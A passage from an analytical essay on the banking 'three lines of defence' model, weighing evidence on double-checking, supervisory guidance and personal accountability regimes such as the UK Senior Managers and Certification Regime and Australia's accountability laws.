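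In the chemical-plant studies, two people did the same job at the same time, whereas a manager and a risk officer usually look at a proposal one after the other and from different positions. The studies are closer to the case where a control office inside the business and a second-line team both monitor the same transactions. A firm with that arrangement could plausibly pay for two sets of checks and get little more benefit than from one.

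In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, which took about 90 minutes. About half worked alone. The others saw red marks that they believed a robot had made in an earlier inspection. The marks were completely accurate for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot appeared to miss five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

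The two groups spent about the same time on the task and looked at about the same area of each board. They gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If this also happens in firms, a record that somebody spent an hour on a file would be weak evidence of how carefully they read it.

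The evidence is rather weak. The groups were small, and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would put the result just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The robot had also marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if the students left those marks in place, each pair found about 98% of the defects, while students working alone found about 80%. Having two checkers therefore still helped, even though the second had become less careful.

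The students who slackened were also in the second position, so they correspond to the risk department, not the head of lending. The experiment supports a worry that risk staff will skim proposals from a division with a good record, but it does not show that the division will be careless because risk staff will review its proposals next.

### Double-checking medicines

Some evidence from real work comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The rate was 29% lower with double checks, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers who found it doubted that it mattered much in practice.

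An Australian hospital let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, a review of safety measures, staff reported four errors in seven months of single checking and five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the comparison could have detected only a very large difference. It also relied on incident reports, and some errors may have gone unreported without a second nurse to notice them.

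*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the two nurses had checked independently. This matters because a second nurse may merely confirm the answer the first has just given. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a more recent systematic review, calls this "primed" confirmation and warns that a completed form does not prove that anybody made an independent check. It also found that nurses often skip the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads or the lack of a second nurse.

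These studies measure the errors left after both nurses have finished. A disappointing result could mean that the first nurse took less care, that the second merely agreed, or that neither made the check. The studies therefore provide little evidence about moral hazard. They are more useful as a warning about sign-offs, because a busy risk officer who reads the lending division's conclusion before forming her own is in much the same position as the second nurse.

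### Does the first checker slacken?

The worry about managers is that they will take less care because they know somebody else will check after them. Experiments that separate the first and second checkers have mostly found that the first does not take less care. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, participants did quality control for a chemical product while also carrying out two other tasks. When the second checker could see the first one's ratings, and those ratings were highly reliable, the second checker did much less checking, but the first did not reduce their effort. When neither could see the other's work, neither loafed. In an earlier study of people searching for cracks in copper components, first inspectors who expected a second inspection detected as many faults as people working alone.

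Cymek's 2024 experiments fit the same pattern. Participants searched images for rare targets in a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in teams of two. When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, there was no sign of loafing. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the teams found more targets than people working alone.

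The likely reason is that someone else will see the first checker's work. Cymek and Manzey had expected no loafing from first checkers whose ratings went on to a colleague, because the colleague could judge them. This matches the case in the model where the manager is worse off if a flaw is caught. It suggests that a head of lending might prepare a proposal more carefully because the risk department will read it, provided that she cares what the department thinks.

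A bank may not meet that condition. The parliamentary commission found that people in the business often saw risk and control staff as an impediment, and a manager who does not respect her reviewers will not be embarrassed when they find a mistake. The participants in these experiments also had little to gain from carelessness except an easier session, while a head of lending can use the time saved to sell more loans. The experiments lasted only hours, so participants could not learn from years of experience that a signature from the risk department is a good defence after a loss. The experiments weaken the claim that people naturally relax when they know a checker is coming, but they cannot rule out that managers do so when their pay and experience encourage it.

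The results on second checkers are easier to apply. Risk staff could estimate the default rate on a new loan before they see the lending division's figure, which would keep them from relying on it. This takes longer, and Cymek's results suggest it may produce more false alarms. The head of lending would then have to answer objections to sound loans.

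## The reply that the model gives managers the risk and firms misapply it

Defenders of the three lines seldom deny that managers in some firms have left risk to the risk department, but they reply that those firms were not following the model. Under the Basel Committee's wording, the business owns its risks, so a head of lending who leaves them to the risk department has failed to do the first line's job.

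Daisley, McGuire and colleagues (2015) made this case for the consultancy Oliver Wyman in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a response to the parliamentary commission. They agreed with the commission that results had been poor. In their experience, banks, insurers and asset managers consistently said they had adopted the model, but few senior managers would trust it when their own livelihoods were at stake. They called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms that doubt the model adopt it half-heartedly, and the poor results then confirm their doubts.

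This account is based on the consultants' impressions of their clients. Oliver Wyman also sells advice on risk management, so it gains when firms decide to implement the model more thoroughly. Managers may equally have lost faith in the model because they tried it seriously and were disappointed.

### Why defenders would keep the lines

Daisley and colleagues reduce the first line to one principle, that people who benefit from taking risks should be accountable for them. If a firm follows it, everyone should know who owns the loans to self-employed borrowers. The reply that firms misapply the model therefore answers the complaint of blurred accountability well, because a firm in which nobody knows who owns a risk has not assigned its roles as the model requires. It answers the complaint of moral hazard less well, because the head of lending may own the loans and still take less care once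 another department reviews her work.

The case for an independent second line starts from the weaknesses of people who take risks for a living, which Daisley and colleagues list as asymmetric incentives, short-termism and natural optimism. If the bank closed its risk department to make the head of lending feel more responsible, she would still earn this year's bonus on loans that might default in three years, and nobody without a stake in the sale would review her default estimate. The numerical model of her effort also supports keeping the department, since even a mediocre one reduced the residual risk when the manager took little care to begin with.

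Daisley and colleagues add that challenge matters most for the decisions that can increase risk most, such as setting strategy, pricing products or buying another company. In the loan example, risk staff would do more good by questioning whether the bank should lend to this group at all, and at what interest rate, than by rereading individual applications.

But few critics want to abolish independent challenge, and the parliamentary commission wanted to strengthen it. The argument is stronger against people who would move risk staff into business teams.

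Defenders also say that no rival scheme divides the work as fully. The critics' proposals give this some support, because most keep the three lines and change something around them. Arndorfer and Minto wanted to add a fourth line of external auditors and supervisors. According to FMSB, the Institute of Internal Auditors showed these outside parties in its 2020 diagram but gave them no formal place, because the idea had little support in the industry. Davies and Zhivitskaya had doubts about the model but left open whether it needed rethinking or could be enhanced.

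The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, in *Evolution*, concedes that perhaps no model will fit every organisation, but argues that firms need one to settle how operating managers, compliance, risk and audit work together. That argument supports having some division of labour, but doesn't show that this one is best. Regulators have also written the three lines into their guidance, which makes it hard for a bank to try anything else, so the lack of a developed alternative is weak evidence of the model's quality.

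FMSB offers a more qualified defence. It calls the model "a force for good" because it made firms pay attention to checks and balances. But it thinks the model has gradually become a separate structure that runs parallel to the firm's overall framework for managing risk. Firms then argue about the structure and who owns it, and pay less attention to whether it prevents failures. FMSB wants them to put "outcome above ownership". This is hard to reconcile with the other defenders' first argument, that the model settles ownership.

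### How supervisors tightened the roles

Bank supervisors have mostly acted as if the model's defenders were right. When they found weaknesses, they tried to define more precisely what each line should do.

For its *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), the Basel Committee sent a questionnaire with 180 questions to 60 systemically important banks in 20 countries. The banks rated themselves, and nobody visited to check their answers. Most reported that they complied fully with the three lines of defence, but their written comments indicated that a few had assigned business-line duties to the second line. The Committee typically used "a few" to mean fewer than ten banks.

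The Committee also found that only about two thirds of the banks had fully implemented risk and control assessments for new products and initiatives. At a few banks, control groups such as compliance or legal were mainly responsible for carrying out these assessments, which the Committee considered inconsistent with the model. Some banks involved their central operational risk function only by giving it a seat on the approval committee, and the Committee doubted that this allowed effective challenge. Many banks had no complete process for monitoring the risks after approval.

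These findings partly support the defenders. A bank that makes its compliance department assess the risks of a new loan has formally assigned the first line's work to someone else, which is not the model's fault. But few banks had done so, and most of the critics' complaints concern managers who formally own a risk but neglect it in practice. A questionnaire that a bank fills in about itself is unlikely to reveal such neglect.

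The Basel Committee concluded that banks had made too little progress with its principles as a whole and told them to refine the assignment of roles. In complex banks, it wanted the lines subdivided. Line 1a would be the business unit and line 1b its own operational risk managers. Line 2a would be other specialists and line 2b the central operational risk function.

The review led the Basel Committee to revise its principles in March 2021, according to a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. Under the revised principles, a bank's procedures for managing change, including new products, should assign roles according to the three lines. Under the Committee's current guidelines, a bank with business units that contain both first-line and second-line staff should also document which duties belong to which line and emphasise the second line's independence.

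The guidelines define a business unit broadly enough to include human resources, finance, operations and technology. For banks that follow Basel, this should settle which line human resources belongs to, since PwC and KPMG had placed it in different lines. The place of finance and IT is less clear, because the Committee also lists them among the departments that typically help the second line to assess risks.

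In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) began telling large banks informally in 2010 that it expected stronger risk management, and turned these expectations into formal standards in 2014. The standards, summarised in a notice proposing to narrow their scope (OCC, 2025), apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Each bank should have a written framework with well-defined roles for "front line units", independent risk management and internal audit. The standards also cover risk limits for front line units, the steps to take when a unit breaches a limit, and pay. For example, a bank would need a process for when and how to inform senior people and the OCC if its lending division exceeded its ceiling on unsecured loans. The standards therefore give the first line specific tasks, rather than only stating that it owns the risk.

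The notice, issued in December 2025, proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. The OCC objected to the standards' "extreme prescriptiveness" and the burden they placed on banks. Exempt banks could design roles to suit their own business, although they would still have to manage their risks soundly. The OCC also asked whether it should rescind the standards, and whether banks still covered should have more freedom to decide which unit does what. It complained that the rules took up too much of the time of boards, staff and examiners, but it did not argue that separate risk functions make managers careless.

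By 1 September, the OCC (2026) had not listed the change among the final rules for 2026, but it had listed a related one. In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, directed examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rule makes it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism and leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). Managers who used to treat the examiner as one more checker will have less reason to do so, and they may face less pressure to fix a weak control before it causes a loss.

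European supervisors have also been moving towards lighter guidance. In July 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published a draft *Guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) and judged that banks' progress on governance had "not generally been sufficient". According to KPMG's *ECB draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the draft makes business lines accountable for the risks they take and allows that the first line may include back-office and support functions such as human resources, legal and IT. The American standards, by contrast, do not ordinarily treat a legal department as a front line unit.

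The ECB never finalised the guide. In June 2026 it announced that it would replace the draft with only a report on good practices (ECB, 2026). The report would come out in early 2027, after the European Banking Authority (EBA) had finished revising its own guidelines on internal governance. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) keeps the three lines. Management Solutions' *Guidelines on internal governance*, a consultancy's summary, reports that banks should keep an up-to-date map of roles and responsibilities at all levels. But the EBA says the guidelines give detailed elements for the second line "in particular". A critic could fairly complain that regulators say the business owns its risks but write most of their instructions for the risk department.

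Supervisors had encouraged banks to adopt the model, so they had their own reasons to blame the way banks used it. Their preference for clearer roles is therefore not independent support for the defenders. It is also unclear how much the extra detail achieved. The Basel Committee complained of insufficient progress in 2014, and the ECB's complaint in 2024 sounded much the same, although the two covered different banks and partly different subjects.

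### What would count against the model

A defender of the model can blame any failure on poor implementation by the firm, so no failure counts as evidence against the model. For example, the defender can say that managers who neglected a risk broke the rule on ownership, or that risk staff who missed it failed to challenge the managers.

Investigations into failures may not correct this. FMSB observes that regulators do not typically cite the design or implementation of the three lines as a root cause in enforcement cases. The Mandarin's *Three lines of defence to help with managing the risks in decision-making* notes that regulatory reviews of failures often express their findings in terms of the model. An investigator who asks what went wrong in each line will probably find something, but is much less likely to conclude that a different arrangement would have made the bank safer.

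Defenders also disagree about what good implementation is. In 2014 the Basel Committee encouraged complex banks to assign duties to lines 1a and 1b. A year later, Daisley and colleagues listed "We play more of a line 1 B role here" among the remarks that should worry a board, and FMSB has since warned that splitting lines can dilute responsibility. After a large loss, defenders could therefore accuse a bank of misapplying the model because it had followed the Committee's advice.

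The consultants' warning signs have a similar problem. They include both widely differing opinions about who plays which role and the remark that "everyone knows their role", which the consultants take as evidence of complacency. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors thinks that disagreements about responsibility may be healthy. These views can be reconciled by saying that staff should agree that the lending division owns the loan but argue about how large it should be. Unless the model's defenders draw that distinction beforehand, they can cite either agreement or disagreement after a loss as evidence that the firm misapplied the model.

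Calling the model "badly implemented" is meaningful only if someone grades the implementation before knowing how the firm fared. Daisley and colleagues offer a reasonable starting point. They would go through the firm process by process, ask the teams involved who plays which role, and see whether the answers match. They would also check that staffing reflects the documented roles and regularly test how much independent challenge takes place. A researcher grading a bank could, for example, ask the lending division, the risk department and IT who is responsible for catching forged tax records.

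With such grades in hand, several findings would count against the model itself:

- Managers in firms with high grades check their own proposals no more carefully than managers in firms with low grades.
- Managers whose ownership is clear to everybody become less careful when the risk department gets stronger. Better implementation could not cure this, because a strong risk department is part of the model.
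- Very few firms earn a high grade, despite years of effort and pressure from supervisors. A way of organising a bank has to work with the managers that banks actually employ.
- Firms that divide the work differently get better results for a similar cost.

The third finding should worry the model's defenders most, because their reply depends on poor implementation being common. If Daisley and colleagues are right that most firms have adopted the model half-heartedly, they should explain why so many firms make the same mistake. Firms may not be trying hard enough, which supervisors can do something about, or the model may be hard to apply outside a few obvious cases.

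*The three lines of defence*, a Risk.net article, gives some support to the second reason. At a conference in London, the same senior risk managers called the model both "perfect" and "hugely flawed". Firms can easily place a bond trader, an operational risk manager or an internal auditor in a line of defence, but they struggle with information security, cyber crime and specialist risk staff who sit with a business line. Regulators differ in how they treat legal, finance and IT departments, which suggests that the difficulty isn't just due to carelessness by banks. The head of lending still has no excuse, since nobody disputes that her division belongs in the first line.

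### Credit and market risk under the same three lines

Defenders can argue more convincingly, instead of blaming bad implementation, that firms that manage operational risk badly often manage credit risk (that borrowers will not repay) and market risk (that prices will move against the bank) well under the same three lines. If a separate risk department made managers disown risk, we would expect them to disown every kind.

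The loan to self-employed borrowers carries more than one of these risks. Ordinary defaults are a credit risk. The bank can count them every month, set a limit on them and subtract the losses from the lending division's profit. Forged tax records are an operational risk, and they are harder to see because a borrower who lied about his income looks like any other borrower who stopped paying. If sales staff push loans on people who cannot afford them, the bank may have to pay compensation years later. The head of lending works with the same risk department in each case, but she has much more reason to watch the ordinary defaults.

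There is little direct evidence that firms manage credit and market risk better than operational risk. The closest is the Basel Committee's 2014 review, in which many banks said they found it harder to set a risk appetite for operational risk than for credit or market risk. They attributed this to the nature of operational risk and its presence throughout the bank. A common measure was operational losses as a percentage of gross revenue, which reflects last year's failures but does little to predict next year's. The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia drew a similar contrast between financial and other risks. However, the banks in the Basel review described the difficulty of setting a risk appetite and did not report how carefully their managers had done it.

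According to FMSB, credit departments, asset and liability management, and spending controls already dominated risk management before 1990, more than a decade before firms adopted the three lines. Banks may therefore be good at managing credit risk because they have practised it for much longer, with the model contributing little.

Banks have not always managed financial risk well either. UBS's losses came from mortgage-backed securities, and the rescues of British banks followed a crisis in which bad loans and falling asset prices caused much of the damage. The defenders' comparison holds for some firms in ordinary years. It shows that managers can own a risk while a separate department checks them, but not that the three lines are why those firms manage the risk well.

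Low credit losses can also hide careless managers. In the numerical model, a very good risk department kept the residual risk low even though the head of lending made almost no effort. A bank with few bad loans may therefore have careful lenders, or careless ones whose mistakes an excellent credit department corrects. To find out, it could sample loan proposals as they leave the lending division and count the flaws before the credit department corrects them.

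## The case for holding named managers personally accountable

Even if everyone at a bank agrees that the head of lending owns her loans, that agreement gives her no reason to look after them. Some reformers would therefore keep the three lines and use the law to penalise named people for neglect. An executive who could lose money or a career over a failed control has a reason to check it, even if a risk department has already done so.

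The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which also criticised the three lines, argued that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". It therefore wanted each important responsibility to belong to one identifiable person. Britain introduced a version of this in 2016, and Australia followed in 2018.

### The Senior Persons proposal

Before the commission reported, British regulators already vetted senior bankers under the Approved Persons Regime. The commission thought this regime gave a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control". Regulators checked people when they took up a post but did not set out what each was responsible for. After a failure, they could rarely hold any individual responsible.

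The commission proposed to replace it with a Senior Persons Regime. A bank would assign every key activity and risk to a specific senior person, who would formally accept responsibility for it. Committees could still make decisions and executives could still delegate tasks, but the named person would remain responsible. Executives could share a responsibility only if it came with the office, as it does for non-executive directors. The assignments would also have to match the real distribution of power in the bank, which would make it harder to nominate a scapegoat. Anyone leaving a post would write a handover certificate listing the issues the successor should know about, so the successor could not easily plead ignorance.

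The regulators liked the idea of holding named managers personally accountable. In its *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the Bank of England agreed that large firms have to delegate tasks, but said that delegation must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people.

The commission's plan for the burden of proof was more contentious. Once regulators had successfully acted against a bank, the relevant senior people would have had to show that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failing or limit its effects. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether the commission had considered the presumption of innocence, which could matter if criminal proceedings accompanied or followed the regulators' action. Parliament wrote a reversed burden into law in 2013 but replaced it in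 2016, and regulators now have to prove that an executive's steps fell short. The difference matters most when records are poor, because an executive with no evidence of reasonable steps would have been in trouble under the commission's plan.

### How the British regime works

The resulting law is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees firms' financial soundness.

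Suppose the bank that lends to self-employed borrowers makes its head of retail banking the senior manager for consumer lending. The head of lending reports to him. Before he starts, the bank must obtain the regulators' approval and send them a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he will manage. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, a single document showing all its senior managers, their duties and their reporting lines. The bank or a regulator can compare the statements with the map to find a risk that nobody is responsible for, or that two executives each believe is the other's responsibility. Forged tax records could easily be such a risk, since lending, operations and IT all have something to do with them.

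The head of lending may well be too junior to count as a senior manager. She would then probably come under the certification part of the regime, which, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), covers staff below senior manager level whose role could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. The bank, rather than the regulator, must assess and certify each of them as fit and proper every year.

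The statements and the map record who is responsible, and the duty of responsibility makes it possible to punish that person. Regulators can act against a senior manager if they can establish three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. At the time, the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened.
3. The senior manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

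### From a failed control to a named executive

Suppose sales staff accept forged tax records for a year, and thousands of people receive loans they cannot repay. The regulators investigate and conclude that the bank's affordability checks broke the rules on consumer lending. They need this finding before they can use the duty of responsibility against anyone, however heavy the losses.

The investigators next check the documents to see who was responsible for consumer lending on the dates in question, and find that it was the head of retail banking. He may reply that the head of lending designed the product and that the risk department approved it. He is still responsible, but both facts are relevant to whether he acted reasonably, because a senior manager can sensibly delegate work to a competent person and rely to some extent on an independent review.

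The case then depends on what the manager did. If he received monthly reports showing that staff were verifying only one tax record in ten, and never asked why, the regulators have a strong case. If he ordered sample checks, paid for more verification staff and followed up each problem that the head of lending reported, he should escape punishment even if a skilled forger still beat the controls. The regulators' civil powers include fines, restrictions on what a person may do, and a ban from the industry.

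If the bank had bought its income check from an outside company, that would not help him much. *Diffused accountability*, a review by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that British and European rules hold firms to account when they fail to oversee their suppliers properly, and that this inevitably affects individual accountability. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over an IT migration that went badly wrong in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its supplier properly.

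### Australia's accountability laws

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime after a series of scandals over bad financial advice, mis-selling and fees for services that customers never received. According to the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the regime began in July 2018 for large banks and July 2019 for the rest. Banks had to assign specific responsibilities to "accountable persons", meaning senior executives and directors. Canestrari-Soh (2021) wrote in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* that the aim was to stop executives from using ignorance and group decisions as excuses, which had also annoyed the British commission.

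A royal commission under the judge Kenneth Hayne then recommended extending the law beyond banks. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced the law for banks in March 2024 and began to cover insurers and pension funds a year later. APRA had enforced the first law alone, but it shares enforcement of the second with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which polices conduct.

The Australian laws reach less far down a firm than the British law because neither has an equivalent of British certification. The head of lending would therefore be outside them unless her job was senior enough. Both Australian laws do, however, require firms to defer part of an executive's variable pay and reduce it if the executive fails in the accountability duties.

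Some other countries have adopted similar laws. A comparison by the consultancy PA Consulting lists Ireland and Hong Kong among those with a regime for senior executives, but shows none for the United States or the European Union as a whole.

### Evidence from Australian banks

The most direct research on these laws is *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* by Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), who combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations covered by the first Australian law. They expected executives who felt more accountable to think more slowly and carefully about risk, and so to make fewer errors caused by overconfidence or going along with a group.

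The interviews largely supported this. In Canestrari-Soh's summary, interviewees reported that executives took more care, made decisions and got problems resolved. Committees showed less groupthink because members knew they would answer as individuals. Senior management consulted the risk and compliance functions more, and directors and assurance teams found their jobs easier because they could tell who was "on the hook". Banks that adopted the law enthusiastically gained more than those that did not.

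In *Risk Governance*, a set of conference slides, Sheedy quotes an interviewee whose bank had worked through five or six case studies with its accountable persons. These workshops lasted hours and helped the bank settle who was responsible where duties overlapped. Another interviewee said, "We can't delegate accountability but we certainly delegate the responsibilities". The Basel Committee's wording tends to obscure a similar distinction.

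The study is weaker evidence about abdication. According to Sheedy's slides, the interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and assurance, and 18 of the 41 were accountable persons. They could see whether business managers had started to ask better questions, and one slide is headed "Line 1 stepping up". But they were reporting on how careful other people were, and they had gained influence under the law they were assessing. The head of lending's own account of why she checks tax records would be stronger evidence, and a count of the forged records she missed would be better still.

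The timing also makes the law's effect hard to isolate, because the Hayne inquiry was exposing misconduct while the banks were implementing the law, and in late 2019 a money-laundering scandal broke at Westpac, one of the country's largest banks. These events gave executives other reasons to be careful. Canestrari-Soh acknowledged this, and argued that the law amplified the banks' response to the scandals. After Westpac, for instance, other banks reviewed their own money-laundering controls and approved spending that they might previously have refused. This is plausible, but without similar banks not covered by the law to compare against, nobody can say how much of the change the law caused.

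APRA also reviewed the law and concluded that it had made individual accountability clearer and more transparent. APRA was assessing a law it enforced, though its conclusion agrees with the interviews. Senior people's impressions may also be unreliable. King & Wood Mallesons' *Bank risk culture*, a law firm's commentary, reports that an APRA survey found a mismatch between how executives and ordinary staff saw their bank's risk culture.

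Taken together, the Australian evidence is good support for the claim that naming people makes it clearer who is responsible for what. It gives some support to the claim that executives take more care as a result, and includes almost nothing on losses or harm to customers.

### Ten years of the British regime

In April 2026, after ten years' experience of the British regime, HM Treasury wanted to keep individual accountability but concluded that several of the legal requirements did not improve governance or conduct any further. Certification drew the most complaints. Firms with many certified staff reported carrying out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority defended it because it reinforced accountability below the senior managers.

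The Treasury drew on 58 responses to its consultation, earlier evidence, and talks with the industry and regulators. Many respondents were financial firms or their trade associations, which know what the regime costs them and have an interest in reducing that cost. Their evidence about paperwork is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show whether managers became more careful after 2016, which the Treasury did not try to measure.

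The government and both regulators aim to halve the burden of the regime in two phases. The first needed no new legislation, and most of its changes took effect on 24 April 2026. These were modest; for example, under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), a criminal records check stays valid for six months instead of three.

The second phase goes further and depends on Parliament. The government plans to remove certification from the statute and let the regulators decide what should replace it. It would also repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and leave these to the regulators' rules. Firms could fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of seeking their approval first. By 27 November 2026 the bill had passed the House of Lords and reached committee stage in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

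EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that on 22 October the regulators opened consultations on their plans for using these powers. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms would still have to check that the affected staff are competent and suitable, but for most of these staff they would report disciplinary cases only if the cases ended in a final written warning or dismissal. The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the FCA expects to settle the rules in the first half of that year and bring them in during the second.

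The duty of responsibility would survive these changes, including for senior managers whose appointment a firm only has to report to the regulators. The head of retail banking would therefore be as exposed as before, while the regulators would know less about the head of lending who works for him. The FCA concedes that risk would rise because it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, but it points to firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* are less comfortable with the switch from approval to notification. If the plans go through, Britain will rely more on a small number of named people to control everyone below them.

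### Managers who manage their own blame

An executive can respond to personal accountability by reducing the risk or by preparing a defence. Michael Power, who worked on the risk culture study discussed earlier, warned about the second response in his 2004 pamphlet *The Risk Management of Everything*. He argued that experts who face growing demands to account for themselves become preoccupied with a secondary risk, the risk to their own reputation. They put effort into records and procedures that will look defensible afterwards, and become less willing to give the frank judgements people need from them.

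In the loan example, the head of retail banking might ask the head of lending to sign a monthly form confirming that her controls work. He could show the form to a regulator, but it would help catch forged tax records only if it prompted her to look for them. She might also reasonably ask her own staff to sign similar forms.

The evidence partly supports Power's worry. The drawback Australian bankers mentioned most often was the work of documenting their "reasonable steps". British firms complained that certificates had become a formality, although the commission that proposed licensing these staff had wanted less box-ticking. Neither finding shows that paperwork displaced judgement. The Australian interviewees reported both more records and better decisions, and saw little sign of excessive fear or stress. Sheedy reported that executives who felt more accountable did not suffer more stress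 at work.

How the law holds managers accountable probably determines whether they think carefully or protect themselves. Sheedy cites the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it improves thinking only under certain conditions. It helps when people learn beforehand that they will have to justify a decision, and when their audience cares more about how they reach it than about the result. People who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to look for arguments in its favour.

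As written, the British duty meets both conditions. Executives know in advance that it applies to them, and regulators must judge the steps they took, not only the outcome. But an investigation starts after something has gone wrong, when steps that seemed reasonable at the time may look careless. Regulators could reduce the temptation to write defensive records by giving weight to what executives asked and changed, and little weight to how many forms they collected.

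### How rare sanctions can be

Canestrari-Soh noted in February 2021 that APRA had not yet brought any enforcement action under the first Australian law, and that some doubted whether it could. In Britain, the £81,620 TSB fine is one of the few against senior managers, and it looks small next to the £48.65 million that the two regulators fined the bank.

The numerical model of a manager's effort shows why the chance of punishment matters. With a second line that caught half of all flaws, the manager made an effort of 0.4 and the residual risk was 6%. Suppose an accountability regime doubles her expected share of the loss from a missed flaw, from 0.05 to 0.10. Her effort returns to 0.8 and the residual risk falls to 2%, the same result as charging her for every flaw. Each missed flaw costs the bank 100, so the regime has to add 5 to her expected penalty for each one. If regulators punish one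 missed flaw in ten, each punishment must cost her 50. If they punish one in a hundred, it must cost her 500, or five times the bank's loss.

Boards of directors, as well as regulators, can penalise managers. Canestrari-Soh argued that under the Australian law, accountability should come mainly from the board, and pointed out that Westpac's chief executive and chairman both left after the money-laundering scandal. Such public departures may frighten other executives more than a fine would. Boards can also cut pay for failures too small to interest a regulator. But investors were pressing boards to act at the time, and Canestrari-Soh warned that the law's effect might fade as people forgot the scandals.

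### The managers below the named executives

Most lending decisions are made well below the level that these laws reach. Sheedy's answer is that executives who feel accountable take a real interest in risk, and junior staff copy them until the behaviour becomes normal. For example, a head of retail banking who fears for his own position would presumably ask the head of lending regularly about forged tax records.

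This is a reasonable hypothesis, but her interviews were mostly with people near the top. Canestrari-Soh found that it depended on the bank, since some had done too little to train executives in how to delegate and manage responsibility. An executive who delegates badly could pass on the paperwork without the concern. The bank can fill this gap itself by including ownership of the loans in the head of lending's job description and basing part of her bonus on how well she manages them. The commission expected banks to do this, and said they should not be able to leave the policing of their staff to regulators.

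### A named risk officer as a new excuse

In Britain the chief risk officer is also a senior manager with a statement of responsibilities. That could bring back the problem the law was meant to solve. If the statement makes her responsible for "fraud risk", the head of retail banking may feel that forged tax records are now officially the chief risk officer's responsibility. The commission's wording left room for this, because it asked banks to assign "key activities" or "key risks" to a senior person, so a bank could assign consumer lending to one executive and its main risk to another.

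Careful drafting can prevent much of this. The chief risk officer's statement can make her responsible for the quality of her department's challenge, and the head of retail banking's statement can make him responsible for the loans and all their risks. If the forged records then cause a breach, regulators can ask him why he didn't control them and her why her staff didn't object.

It is harder to stop executives from relying on her informally. The Australian finding that senior management consulted the risk function more could mean that executives were thinking harder about risk, or that they wanted a second name on the file. The interviewees, many of whom worked in risk, saw this as good news. A researcher could tell the two apart by checking when executives asked, since those who want advice will ask while the size of the loan is still open and those who want cover will usually ask just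 before signing.

Britain's reforms could make such reliance more common. Some respondents told the Treasury that cutting too many senior management roles might leave gaps in accountability or put a disproportionate load on the remaining managers. The Treasury concluded that regulators could already change the number of roles without new legislation. If they reduce it, a bank would find it hard to drop its chief risk officer from the list, but easier to drop the heads of individual businesses. The head of a division that makes loans might then no longer be accountable by name, while the chief risk officer, whose department reviews those loans, still would be.

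## What studies of banks show about who takes responsibility

Critics and defenders of the three lines disagree about whether a bank's head of lending takes less care because a risk department will review her proposal. Researchers could in principle measure this. Laboratory studies of double-checking tend to support the defenders, but their participants did not earn bonuses for selling loans. Studies of real banks are closer to her situation, but most don't measure how much care managers take.

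### Front-line staff who had not heard of the first line

Zhivitskaya worked in the risk department at a large investment bank for eight weeks in 2012 and at a global insurer for nine weeks in 2013. She also did more than 60 interviews at these and other firms, mostly in London. Staff in the second and third lines all used those names for themselves, but none of the front-line employees she talked to called themselves the first line, and many did not know what the phrase meant.

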